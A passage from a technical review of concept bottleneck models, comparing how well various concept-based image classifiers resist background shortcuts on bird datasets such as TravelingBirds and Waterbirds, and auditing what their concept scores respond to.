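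Later work does not confirm that coop-CBM improves on an ordinary bottleneck. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) tuned coop-CBM more extensively than its other models and still found negligible differences from a standard concept bottleneck model, except in how it responded to corrections on a dataset of animals. Those experiments did not change the image backgrounds, but another group's did.

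### Models trained on ordinary photographs

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, retrained coop-CBM and four other models to compare them with their own, the reliability-enhanced concept embedding model (RECEM). They trained every model on the original CUB photographs and changed the backgrounds only in the test, although they describe the experiment as a test on TravelingBirds. The models could therefore learn whatever links between species and scene exist in ordinary bird photographs, but no artificial ones.

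RECEM adds two kinds of training to a concept embedding model. The first uses a separate encoder to collect image information unrelated to the concepts, such as the background. An adversarial loss discourages this encoder from keeping anything that identifies the species, and a penalty makes its output statistically independent of the concept embeddings. The second mixes the embedding of each concept present in an image with that concept's average embedding over many images, so "black wing" should have nearly the same vector for a crow on a lawn as for a cormorant on a rock.

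The next table gives each model's accuracy with a ResNet-34, averaged over five seeds. The fuzzy CBM passes on concept scores between 0 and 1, while the Boolean CBM rounds them to 0 or 1.

| Model | Ordinary CUB | Random scenes | Loss in points | Black background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean CBM | 72.5% | 56.2% | 16.3 | 56.1% |
| Fuzzy CBM | 74.2% | 59.0% | 15.2 | 59.1% |
| ProbCBM | 76.3% | 60.2% | 16.0 | 61.1% |
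| CEM | 79.0% | 60.2% | 18.8 | 62.1% |
| Coop-CBM | 79.1% | 59.5% | 19.6 | 61.3% |
| RECEM | 79.8% | 64.1% | 15.7 | 65.0% |

RECEM was the most accurate on every background. Its accuracy fell 3 points less than that of CEM, the model it extends, so the added training seems to reduce sensitivity to the background. But the fuzzy CBM's accuracy fell by about the same amount as RECEM's without any such training. Most of RECEM's lead over the simpler models on new scenes was already present on ordinary photographs.

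Coop-CBM lost the most accuracy. It beat the fuzzy CBM by 5 points on ordinary photographs, but the two were nearly equal on random scenes. It also predicted only 89.9% of concepts correctly on ordinary CUB, compared with about 96% for the other models. Its extra label loss may have improved species predictions through information that had little to do with the concepts and was less useful on a new background.

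Rounding the concept scores did not help either. The Boolean CBM lost slightly more than the fuzzy one, so the background cannot have done its harm mainly through the decimals. As in the original experiment, incorrect concept predictions are the likelier cause.

Black backgrounds remove all scenery, so accuracy should have recovered on them if misleading scenes had caused most of the loss. It rose by 2 points at most. The models may have relied on each bird's usual surroundings, or accuracy may have stayed low because the images were unlike any in training. Either could also explain part of the loss on TravelingBirds. Cai and colleagues did not include a black-box model, so their experiment can rank concept models but cannot show whether concepts help.

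### Masking without concept labels

Other methods improve accuracy on TravelingBirds without any concept labels. *AIM* does so with a network that learns which parts of the image to ignore:

1. The network processes the image in stages, each of which produces a grid of features.
2. At several stages, a small additional network chooses which cells of the grid to keep.
3. The model sets the other cells to zero, combines the remaining features across stages and classifies the bird from them.
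4. A penalty of $(r - \tau)^2$ controls $r$, the share of cells that the model keeps. The target $\tau$ falls from 100% to 25% or 35% over the course of training.

The method uses only species labels. It raised accuracy on TravelingBirds from 59.5% to 77.4% with ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer convolutional network, from 50.2% to 65.2% with a ResNet-50, and from 19.5% to 45.1% with a ResNet-101. On ConvNeXt-tiny, keeping 25% of the cells worked better than keeping 35%, which gave about 71% accuracy. In the best model, 85% of the weight in the heatmaps that explain its predictions fell on the bird, up from 74%.

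It is not obvious why this works. In training, the scene predicts the species perfectly, so a mask that kept a quarter of the scene and hid the bird would fit the labels just as well. *AIM* proposes that a network that can keep only some features will keep those that generalise best, but bird and scene features both generalise within the training distribution. A bird may simply be easier to fit into a small mask, because it occupies one compact region while the clues to a scene are spread across the picture. This advantage could disappear for small birds or for scenes with one distinctive object.

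The gains of 15 to 26 points from masking are at least as large as the 13 to 15 points that Koh and colleagues gained from concept labels. The networks differ, so the comparison is not evidence that masking is better, but the masking results show that a model can become much more robust on this dataset without any human description of the birds.

### Comparing results across papers

The black-box results in *AIM* also show that accuracy depends heavily on the network. Across these models and the Inception-v3 of Koh and colleagues, black-box accuracy on TravelingBirds ranges from 19.5% to 59.5%. That 40-point range is almost three times the advantage of concepts in the original experiment. A plain ConvNeXt-tiny did better than every bottleneck model Koh and colleagues trained, and slightly better than the energy-based model.

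| Study | Backgrounds in training | Backgrounds in the test | Black-box accuracy | Concept-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | One scene category per species | Categories shuffled | 37.3% (Inception-v3) | 50.4–51.8% (Inception-v3) |
| *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* | One scene category per species | Categories shuffled | – | 58.4% (ResNet-101) |
| *AIM* | One scene category per species | Categories shuffled | 19.5% (ResNet-101), 50.2% (ResNet-50), 59.5% (ConvNeXt-tiny) | – |
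| Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou | Colour linked to species at 80% | Link reduced to 30% | 27.7% | 30.8–36.2% |
| Cai and colleagues | Original photographs | Random scenes | – | 56.2–64.1% (ResNet-34) |

A dash means that the study did not train such a model for this test. Comparing rows can be badly misleading. The energy-based model scored 39 points higher than the plain ResNet-101 in *AIM*, which has the same architecture, but part of that gap probably comes from training rather than concepts. The plain ResNet-101 did far worse than the smaller ResNet-50 in the same paper, so something about its training probably suited it poorly. It was also weak on ordinary CUB, at 76.4%, while *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* got 82.6% from its own black-box model. The number of training images may also differ between studies. *AIM* held out a fifth of them for validation, while Koh and colleagues,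 at least on ordinary CUB, added the validation images back before the final training.

Concepts do not help with every change in the images. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou added noise, blur, snow, fog and other corruptions to CUB photographs. The black-box model averaged 63.3% over seven corruptions, the joint bottleneck 63.4% and the independent bottleneck 62.3%. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compared a ResNet-50 with a post-hoc concept bottleneck model on geometric changes and on changes to the concepts themselves, and also found no consistent gain in robustness. Neither result concerns backgrounds, but both support Koh and colleagues' warning that the benefit depends on the kind of shift.

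No later study in the table repeats the original comparison by training a black-box model and a bottleneck model on TravelingBirds with the same network. The closest is the experiment with coloured backgrounds, which found a gap of 3 to 5 points for the same three bottleneck designs. The larger gap of 13 to 15 points still comes from one network, one assignment of scenes and one set of concepts.

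## Controlled experiments on models whose concepts come from text or are learned from images

Every CUB attribute describes a bird, so a model trained on those attributes has no concept for the sea. Text-concept and prototype models don't need annotated attributes, and their concepts can describe the background as well as the bird. If such a model relies on the background, "lake" or a patch of foliage may appear in its list of concepts, and a person can notice it and try to delete it.

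### How scenery enters the concept list

In a text-concept model, the score of a phrase $c_j$ is typically the cosine similarity between its CLIP vector, $\phi_T(c_j)$, and that of the image, $\phi_I(x)$:

$$z_j(x) = \cos\big(\phi_I(x),\, \phi_T(c_j)\big).$$

Developers can add a concept just by writing a phrase, so they can start with hundreds. During training, a penalty pushes most of the sparse label predictor's weights to zero, leaving only the most useful concepts.

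On Waterbirds, the concept "lake" is very useful because the background alone gives the right class for 95% of training images. Few single properties of a bird predict the class as well. The penalty also favours one strong scene concept over a dozen weaker bird concepts.

Enouen and Galhotra combined two concept lists for their experiments. The first was a general-purpose vocabulary from DISC, an earlier method by Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, and contains colours, textures, household objects and scenery such as "bamboo", "beach" and "harbor". The second was the set of CUB attributes, rewritten as phrases. They kept the scenery to give users something to find. They added the bird attributes because no concept in the DISC vocabulary separates waterbirds from landbirds well, so with that vocabulary alone a user would have had to delete everything. Their experiments therefore show what a model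 does when background concepts are available, not how often a developer's own list would include them.

Prototype models can learn background scenery without being given a list of concepts. Enouen and Galhotra used PIP-Net, a later relative of ProtoPNet that learns image patches as concepts, partly with training losses that need no labels. Two of the six most active prototypes in a PIP-Net trained on Waterbirds showed bamboo, which fills many of the dataset's land scenes.

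Other models, such as DN-CBM (Rao et al., 2024), learn concepts from CLIP's image vectors and name them afterwards. Rao and colleagues also tested removing unwanted concepts.

### Accuracy before any correction

Enouen and Galhotra trained each model on the standard Waterbirds training set with three random seeds. The post-hoc concept bottleneck model (Post-hoc CBM) averaged 63.5% accuracy, with 25.8% on its worst group. PIP-Net averaged 92.3%, with 71.9% on its worst group.

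PIP-Net's worst-group score is within the 60% to 80% range of black-box ResNet-50s given standard training for more than one epoch with ordinary settings. But PIP-Net uses ConvNeXt-tiny, which also did better than a ResNet-50 on TravelingBirds, so matching those scores is no evidence that prototypes help.

The Post-hoc CBM did much worse than black-box models built on CLIP. Zaazou and Thomas got 61.6% on the worst group by fitting a linear layer directly to CLIP's features, and 51.3% with no training. Differences in CLIP version and tuning may explain part of the gap. The small number of concepts is another likely reason. The penalty left the Post-hoc CBM with only about 10 to 30, while an ordinary linear layer can use every direction in CLIP's vector space. PIP-Net kept about 100 to 200 prototypes and trained its whole network on the birds, whereas the Post-hoc CBM trained only its last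 layer.

Another group, whose own model is discussed below, ran Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds and reported 57.9%, compared with the 25.8% above. Concept lists, backbones and tuning vary so much between papers that a single worst-group accuracy is weak evidence about the design.

### Deleting the background concepts

Six computer science graduate students then inspected the trained models, two per model, and marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task. For PIP-Net, they looked at the ten training patches that activated each prototype most, and could also open three full images. For the Post-hoc CBM, they read the phrases the model had kept. On Waterbirds, each pair agreed 97.9% of the time about PIP-Net's patches, but only 51.4% of the time about the phrases.

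Enouen and Galhotra deleted the marked concepts by setting their weights to zero. PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy rose from 71.9% to 74.4%, but the Post-hoc CBM's fell from 25.8% to 13.9%. They suggest that the Post-hoc CBM, which has a short list of concepts, had relied on the dominant shortcut instead of useful bird concepts, so too little useful information remained after the deletion.

Another, simpler cause may be that concept scores are not centred on zero, so deleting a concept removes a roughly constant amount from the class score as well as the part that varies between images. Suppose "lake" has a weight of 40 and scores 0.15 on land and 0.25 on water. It then adds between 6 and 10 to the waterbird score, and training will have set the model's constant term to about −8 to compensate. Deleting "lake" leaves the −8 in place, so the model classifies almost every bird as a landbird. Deleting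 "forest" can shift predictions towards waterbird.

The spread of the results supports this explanation. In a second experiment, Enouen and Galhotra had a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, mark the phrases instead of the students, and it marked more of them. After deletion, worst-group accuracy was 2.5% and average accuracy was 64.6%, with a standard deviation of 20.7 points. Always answering "landbird" would get about 78% of the test images right, and always answering "waterbird" about 22%. One would expect such a variable average and a worst group near zero if some of the edited models answered mostly "landbird" and others mostly "waterbird".

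Refitting the label predictor after the deletion should correct the constant term, and it raised the Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy to 33.2% with the students' marks and 38.0% with GPT-3.5's. But the refitted model relied on new background concepts. The original model had used "harbor" and "lake" for waterbirds and "forest" and "tree" for landbirds. After refitting, the top five concepts included "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds. Users had seen only the phrases in use, so near-synonyms further down the list were still available, and these still helped predict the labels in the training images. "Green primary color" was also among the top landbird concepts. It nominally describes the bird, but CLIP may score it higher when there is foliage behind the bird.

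PIP-Net gained even less from ordinary retraining, reaching 72.5%, below the result of deletion alone. Because its whole network was retrained, it could relearn the scenery in other prototypes.

### CBDebug

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, changes the training set as well as the model, because the training set caused the shortcut. It uses the marked concepts to estimate which training images break the correlation, without needing background labels.

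1. **Score.** The trained model computes the scores of the marked concepts on every training image. If a user has marked "lake" and "forest", each image gets two numbers, which together indicate its background.
2. **Reweight.** The method makes a copy of these scores and the class labels, and shuffles the labels in the copy so that they no longer have any relation to the scores. It then trains a small classifier to distinguish real pairs of scores and labels from shuffled ones. If $\eta_i$ is the estimated probability that image $i$'s pair comes from the shuffled copy, the image's weight is
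$$u_i = \frac{\eta_i}{1-\eta_i}.$$
A waterbird with a high score for "forest" is rare in the real data and more common in the shuffled data, so it gets a large weight.
3. **Augment.** Images with small weights mostly follow the training correlation. The method alters each image with probability
$$p_i = \left(\frac{u_{\max}-u_i}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 2,$$
and keeps its label. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches that activate the marked prototypes. For the Post-hoc CBM, it blends the photograph with a generated picture of a marked concept, in proportions of three to one.
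4. **Retrain.** PIP-Net trains for another 30 epochs on the weighted and altered images. The Post-hoc CBM refits only its label predictor.

The ratio in the second step estimates the same quantity as Makar and colleagues' formula, but uses concept scores instead of true background labels. The table compares the average weights for one of the six users with the weights, calculated from the group sizes, that would remove the correlation exactly.

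| Group | Training images | Weight that removes the correlation | Average CBDebug weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

CBDebug identified the exceptions fairly well from the concept scores, but gave them only about half the weight they needed. In the original training set, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds are on water. With CBDebug's weights, these shares become about 61% and 12%. They would be equal if the background carried no information about the class. The augmentation is meant to weaken the remaining link between background and class, but it picks a marked concept at random, so a waterbird on a lake may get another picture of water blended into it instead of bamboo.

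The next table shows the results with the students' marks. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three seeds for the original models and over six sessions for the rest.

| Treatment | Post-hoc CBM, average | Post-hoc CBM, worst group | PIP-Net, average | PIP-Net, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.5% | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 92.3% | 71.9% ± 2.7 |
| Deletion only | 61.2% | 13.9% ± 15.8 | 92.6% | 74.4% ± 2.2 |
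| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 66.9% | 33.2% ± 6.4 | 92.4% | 72.5% ± 1.0 |
| Augmentation only | 64.5% | 25.9% ± 11.4 | 92.4% | 75.5% ± 2.9 |
| Reweighting only | 80.0% | 55.6% ± 15.2 | 93.2% | 74.2% ± 4.8 |
| CBDebug | 73.6% | 51.9% ± 16.2 | 93.7% | 79.4% ± 4.3 |

CBDebug doubled the Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy and raised PIP-Net's by 7.5 points. Reweighting accounts for the Post-hoc CBM's whole gain. Reweighting alone scored six points higher than the full method on average and slightly higher on the worst group, although the worst-group difference is much smaller than the spread between sessions. Reweighting alone also did better with GPT-3.5's marks, reaching 61.9% compared with 58.3% for CBDebug. This is plausible because the Post-hoc CBM's concept scores are fixed, so blended images can change only the weights of its last layer. PIP-Net can learn new prototypes from the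 altered images, and it did best with both steps.

With a standard deviation of 16 points, one user's session could easily end near 35% and another's near 70%. Enouen and Galhotra attribute much of this variation to the Post-hoc CBM's sensitivity to initialisation and to randomness in training. Users also disagreed about half the time over which phrases to delete, which probably added to the spread. The improvement over the original model is still large compared with the uncertainty in the mean, which is about 7 points for six sessions.

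The researchers also tested three other methods on PIP-Net. ProtoPDebug, which penalises the network for responding to patches that users have marked, brought no improvement (71.6%). The other two methods need no human marks. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives more weight to images that a first model misclassifies, and Learning from Failure (LfF) gives more weight to images that a deliberately biased model does poorly on. Tuned without group labels, JTT reached 71.7% and LfF reached 75.4%. The gain from the users' marks over LfF was therefore about four points.

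### Bird concepts alone, background concepts alone

CBDebug changes the concepts and the training weights at the same time, so its results do not show how much the choice of concepts matters. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* varies only the concepts. It uses Enouen and Galhotra's list of 533 phrases and compares two label predictors that may each use ten concepts per class. One is the usual sparse linear layer. The other, the Hoeffding model, adds up a separate curve for each concept,

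$$f(x) = b + \sum_j f_j\big(z_j(x)\big),$$

and estimates the curves from an ensemble of decision trees. A curve can jump when a score passes a threshold and stay flat elsewhere, which a single weight cannot express.

Using curves did not stop the Hoeffding model from relying on the background. It used four bird concepts, such as "hooked seabird beak" and "duck-like body", and seven others that the researchers classed as background, six for each class. The background concepts included "harbor", "lake", "sea" and "tree", and textures such as "lacelike".

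The report of the experiment is inconsistent about whether the training data includes the rare groups. A caption describes them as absent, but the dataset's description gives 4,795 training images with birds "predominantly" on their usual backgrounds. This matches the standard version, which has 240 exceptions.

Both models improved when retrained on the bird concepts alone and got worse when retrained on the background concepts alone. The table gives the accuracy in each group.

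| Label predictor and concepts | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all concepts | 99.7% | 61.2% | 22.1% | 88.3% |
| Linear, bird concepts only | 99.6% | 74.5% | 35.2% | 77.3% |
| Linear, background concepts only | 99.6% | 50.1% | 14.6% | 86.9% |
| Hoeffding, all concepts | 99.6% | 58.0% | 34.9% | 89.3% |
| Hoeffding, bird concepts only | 98.9% | 68.1% | 41.3% | 82.7% |
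| Hoeffding, background concepts only | 99.1% | 47.6% | 23.2% | 90.0% |

The bird-only models are the most informative. None of their concepts names a background, yet both models' accuracy on waterbirds is about 41 percentage points higher on water than on land. Their worst-group accuracies of 35% and 41% do not support the paper's conclusion that bird concepts suffice for robust classification. CLIP scores the whole picture, so a lake behind the bird can raise the score for "duck-like body". The training set then favours a label predictor that relies on the bird phrases that respond to water.

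The names of the background concepts are not reliable either. A classifier that used only the scene would misclassify every bird in both rare groups, but the background-only models classified about half of the landbirds on water correctly. Unclear scenes in the dataset may explain some of this. A gull in a forest may also raise the score for "sea".

Deleting the background concepts without retraining again gave poor results. The linear model's class-balanced accuracy fell to 50%, the same as always giving one answer, and the paper describes the model as a trivial predictor. The paper's figures for the separate groups do not fit this description. Accuracy was 100% on both usual groups and 0% on both rare groups, as expected of a model that uses only the background. This is hard to explain if every background concept had been deleted.

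### Scoring concepts by image region

If scoring concepts on the whole picture distorts the score for "duck-like body", a model could score them on separate parts instead. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model called SEG-MIL-CBM. For each image, CLIP selects the phrases that match best, a detector draws boxes around the corresponding objects, and a segmentation model turns each box into a mask. The classifier then receives the cut-out regions instead of the full picture.

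For each region $i$, a network computes concept scores, and a linear layer turns them into a score $g_{i,y}$ for every class $y$. An attention module decides how much each region counts. The final class score is

$$\ell_y = \sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\, g_{i,y}, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_{i,y} = 1.$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one region, so a user can check whether the bird or the lake contributed more to "waterbird". The phrases can still include scenery, and a lake can be a region of its own, but the attention module can learn to give that region little weight.

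Eisenberg and colleagues tested the model on Waterbirds and on Pawrious, a set of generated pictures of dogs. In the Pawrious training images, 90% of companion dogs are in snow and 90% of working dogs are in the jungle.

| Model | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Pawrious, average | Pawrious, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, standard training | 97.3% | 60.0% | 98.6% | 75.6% |
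| Label-Free CBM | 81.8% | 54.6% | 94.7% | 46.7% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 80.6% | 57.9% | 91.2% | 19.3% |
| SALF-CBM | 78.9% | 65.1% | – | – |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 85.7% | 72.0% | 97.7% | 87.4% |

The Label-Free CBM and the Post-hoc CBM give each concept one score for the whole image. Both had lower worst-group accuracy than the black-box model on both datasets, and the gap was very large on Pawrious. SALF-CBM scores concepts on a grid of image positions and came closest to SEG-MIL-CBM, but Eisenberg and colleagues tested their own version of it because the full training code was not public.

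SEG-MIL-CBM's 12-point lead over the black-box model on Waterbirds overstates its advantage. The black-box model's 60.0% is an early result from Sagawa and colleagues, and some later ResNet-50s with standard training scored higher than SEG-MIL-CBM. Eisenberg and colleagues also used group labels on the validation images to choose their model's settings. DFR, which uses such labels more directly, reached 92.9%. The black-box model's average is reweighted, so it is not comparable with the concept models' averages.

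Further experiments on Waterbirds, with a different backbone, tested individual parts of the design. The full model scored 71.3% on its worst group. A version that treated the whole image as a single region scored 68.7%, so dividing the image added 2.6 points, with a standard deviation of just over 1 point for each result. Giving every region equal weight lowered the score to 66.5%. Training without the loss that ties the concept scores to their phrases gave 72.0%, so the concepts' meanings made no measurable contribution to robustness. Eisenberg and colleagues value that loss mainly for keeping the explanations readable.

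They also tested a trained model on 1,000 images with some of the pixels blanked out. When they kept only the pixels inside the masks, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%, although accuracy on the two usual groups fell by about 9 points. When they kept only the pixels outside the masks, worst-group accuracy was 30.3%. That is higher than a pure background rule would score, perhaps because the blank area still has the outline of a bird. The rise to 78.1% suggests that even a model built from regions relied somewhat on the scenery around the bird.

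### Adapting to the new backgrounds

A developer could also leave training unchanged and adjust the concept model when the backgrounds change. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) proposes CONDA, a method that does this without labels for the new images or access to the training images.

CONDA first assigns each new image a provisional label. It uses the more confident prediction from two black-box predictors built on the same CLIP features, one used without further training and one with a linear layer fitted to the original data. Then, one batch of images at a time, it shifts the concept directions so that the scores for each provisional class resemble those from training, refits the label predictor to the provisional labels, and adds a few new concept directions to cover what the existing ones miss.

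Choi and colleagues tested three kinds of concept model on Waterbirds with a shift between the training and test data. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average accuracy over the two classes, then the accuracy on the worse class. The second figure, which they call "worst", is not comparable with the worst-group accuracies above, which are for the worst of the four groups.

| Model | Average before the shift | After the shift | After adaptation |
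|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no training | 82.6% | 61.1% / 42.5% | – |
| CLIP, linear layer | 97.4% | 54.1% / 44.7% | – |
| Post-hoc CBM, general-purpose phrases | 97.8% | 32.0% / 27.8% | 60.7% / 43.0% |
| Concept directions learned from the data | 98.8% | 45.0% / 38.7% | 61.1% / 41.9% |
| Phrases from GPT-3 | 98.8% | 46.2% / 35.3% | 62.7% / 44.0% |

Every concept model was at least as accurate as the linear layer before the shift and clearly less accurate after it. This is the closest comparison for text concepts, because all five models use the same CLIP backbone. All three concept models scored below 50% after the shift, worse than guessing between two classes, so they must have learned to use something that was associated with the wrong class in the new images, most likely the background.

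The concept list probably matters too. The Post-hoc CBM fell furthest, and it used general-purpose phrases of the kind that Enouen and Galhotra found could not separate the two classes of birds. A model with almost no useful bird concepts must rely mostly on the background to classify images.

Adaptation added 16 to 29 points to the average, but only brought the concept models to about the level of CLIP without training. This is unsurprising, since CONDA's guessed labels come partly from CLIP, so the concept model in effect learns to imitate a black-box model that relies less on the training backgrounds. Refitting the label predictor alone did about as well as the whole method on this kind of shift.

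### What a visible shortcut is worth

Enouen and Galhotra argue that concept models with human annotations can also learn shortcuts, but that these are hidden among the other concepts, while models that find their own concepts make the shortcuts explicit. The experiments support this only for detecting shortcuts. Students with no stated expertise in birds could find the bamboo in PIP-Net, and they nearly always agreed on it. A CUB model has no comparable concept to mark, because any influence of the sea is inside a score with a name such as "hooked beak".

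Reporting a visible shortcut also takes little effort. A user of the Post-hoc CBM reads 10 to 30 phrases, whereas group DRO needs a background label for each of 4,795 training images. GPT-3.5 marked the concepts about as well as the students did, at least for phrases. But the marks have to guide the retraining, because deletion alone made the Post-hoc CBM worse, and ordinary retraining led it to use scenery again through differently named concepts.

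Even after the repair, PIP-Net's 79.4% is more than 10 points below group DRO and DFR, and the Post-hoc CBM's 51.9% is far below both. CBDebug treats a marked concept as irrelevant to every class, so it can't remove a concept for one class and keep it for another. Users can also mark only what the model displays, so they can't mark the part of the shortcut that remains in the bird-only models, where the lake affects the prediction through the score for "duck-like body".

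## Audits of what concept scores respond to

A concept predictor can get "black wing" right from the bird's head, its overall look or the scene, so accuracy after a background shift does not show whether the score depends on the wing. Several groups have therefore examined the scores themselves by measuring how much species information they carry, hiding parts of the bird, or changing one attribute of the bird and keeping the rest.

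Saralajew and colleagues distinguish leakage from poor grounding. In leakage, the label predictor receives information that the named concepts do not express, through a concept embedding or the exact values of the scores. In poor grounding, a score rests on evidence that a person would not accept for the concept, such as head shape for a wing-colour concept. An image background can be involved in both failures. Information about a coffee shop in the background may reach the label predictor through an embedding, or the coffee shop may change the "black wing" score itself.

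### Measuring leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which is the amount that $A$ reveals about $B$. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's score or vector for it, and $Y$ the species. Task leakage and inter-concept leakage occur when, respectively,

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

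Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes 7.6 bits of information. A class-level concept that 20 of them share, such as "black wing", provides 0.47 bits. If the "black wing" score provides 3 bits about the species, most of that is leakage.

These quantities are hard to compute for vectors, so researchers estimate them. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define one score for each kind of leakage and find both kinds in concept embedding models (CEMs). *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) tests its estimate on synthetic data with a known amount of leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a training penalty that discourages each part of the bottleneck from carrying anything except its own concept.

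A simpler test is to train a model with a single concept. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, using knee X-rays for which ten concepts describe the severity of arthritis. A predictor given the true value of one concept had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The joint bottleneck model's error with one concept was only 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as its 0.42 with all ten, so its single score evidently carried much more information than the concept. The independent model's error was 0.58 to 0.79, close to that of the predictor given true values.

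These measures might all miss reliance on the background, so grounding needs a separate test. In TravelingBirds, a concept predictor that recognised only the training scenes could give the correct yes-or-no value for every concept. Its scores would contain exactly as much species information as the true concepts, and neither inequality would hold.

### How much species information the scores carry

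Researchers fit a probe, which is a simple classifier, to a trained model's internal values to find out what information they contain. Saralajew and colleagues froze a joint CBM and a CEM, both trained on full CUB photographs, and used logistic regression to predict the species from the concept scores. They repeated this with scores rounded to "present" or "absent" and, for the CEM, with its concept vectors. If a model is much more accurate than the probe on its scores, its label predictor is probably using information that the scores lack.

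| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Joint CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| CEM, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Joint CBM, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

The CEM was 7 points more accurate than a probe on its concept scores with class-level labels, and 15 points more accurate with per-image labels. A probe on the CEM's vectors recovered most or all of the difference, so the vectors contained information missing from the scores, and the gap was not just the result of a weak probe. The joint CBM's gap of 3.6 points is harder to interpret because its label predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe was not.

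With class-level labels, rounding the scores to yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy by less than one point, so those answers contained nearly all the species information. This fits the earlier result that a CBM with rounding lost as much accuracy on new scenes as one without. For 70.5% of test images, the CEM's rounded answers were closest to the attribute list of the correct species.

CUB's annotations cannot account for these figures, because species can be predicted from the true per-image concepts with only 37.5% accuracy. This is a rough reference rather than a ceiling, since the annotations contain mistakes and a network may detect shades of colour that a yes-or-no label omits. But even the scores of the joint CBM trained on these per-image labels gave 57% accuracy, about 20 points more than the labels themselves.

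The CEM's 94.9% accuracy on the class-level concept labels is also too high, since a predictor that reproduced the per-image labels perfectly would score only about 82%. Some of the difference may come from correcting annotators' mistakes, but much of it probably comes from recognising the species.

### Restricting the features to small patches

To find out where the species information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues trained concept models that differ in how much of the image each feature can depend on. A late feature in a ResNet-50 can depend on most of the image, while each feature in a BagNet depends on one square patch, 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide in these experiments. A 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the 224-by-224 input.

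For each concept $i$, the network computes a vector $z_i(u,v)$ at every position $(u,v)$ and compares it with a learned vector $p_i$. The concept score is the best match anywhere in the image:

$$s_i(x) = \max_{u,v}\, \cos\big(z_i(u,v),\, p_i\big).$$

With a BagNet, anyone can trace a score to the patch that produced it. The models learned only from class-level concept labels, and a probe then predicted the species from their scores.

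| Features | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, most of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, species could be predicted from the concept scores with 43% accuracy, fairly close to the 37.5% possible with the true per-image concepts. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50's scores came from outside a local patch. Smaller patches also made the concepts harder to predict, since a beak or wing pattern may not fit into 9 pixels.

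Adding the label loss to the 33-pixel model raised the species accuracy recoverable from its scores from 43% to 55%, but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Species information can also enter the scores through the overall strength of the network's features. In an ordinary CBM, a concept score is the product of two vector lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and the lengths explained 99.7% of the variation in scores. A longer feature vector can therefore raise many concept scores at once without matching any concept better. Removing both lengths reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

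Saralajew and colleagues trained all the models in this series on crops around the bird, which remove most of the scenery, so a 33-pixel patch leaves out mostly the rest of the bird. The fall from 72% to 43% therefore does not measure reliance on the background. They list background, pose and other body parts as possible sources of the extra information, but the experiment does not separate them. They also acknowledge that replacing a ResNet-50 with a BagNet may change more than the patch size.

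A model that scores concepts from small patches can still rely on the background. Its best match for "blue wing" could be a patch of sky, and the model would still count as local. One could test this directly by pasting the same birds onto new scenes and measuring how much each concept score changes, which requires only the CUB masks and a trained model.

### Where on the bird the evidence lies

Saliency maps estimate how strongly each pixel affects an output. In the maps that Margeloiu and colleagues made for CUB, the "wing pattern" score depended on the whole bird, and the "leg colour" score did not depend on the leg. Both joint and independent models had this problem, so leaving out the label loss did not solve it. But the evidence is a few example pictures, and the researchers warn that existing saliency methods may not suit concept models.

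Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the idea into a measurement:

1. Crop the photograph to the bird.
2. Make a map of the image regions that contribute to a concept score.
3. Draw a box 90 pixels wide around the map's highest point.
4. Check whether the box contains the body part that the concept describes.
5. Average the result over all images with the concept, then over all concepts.

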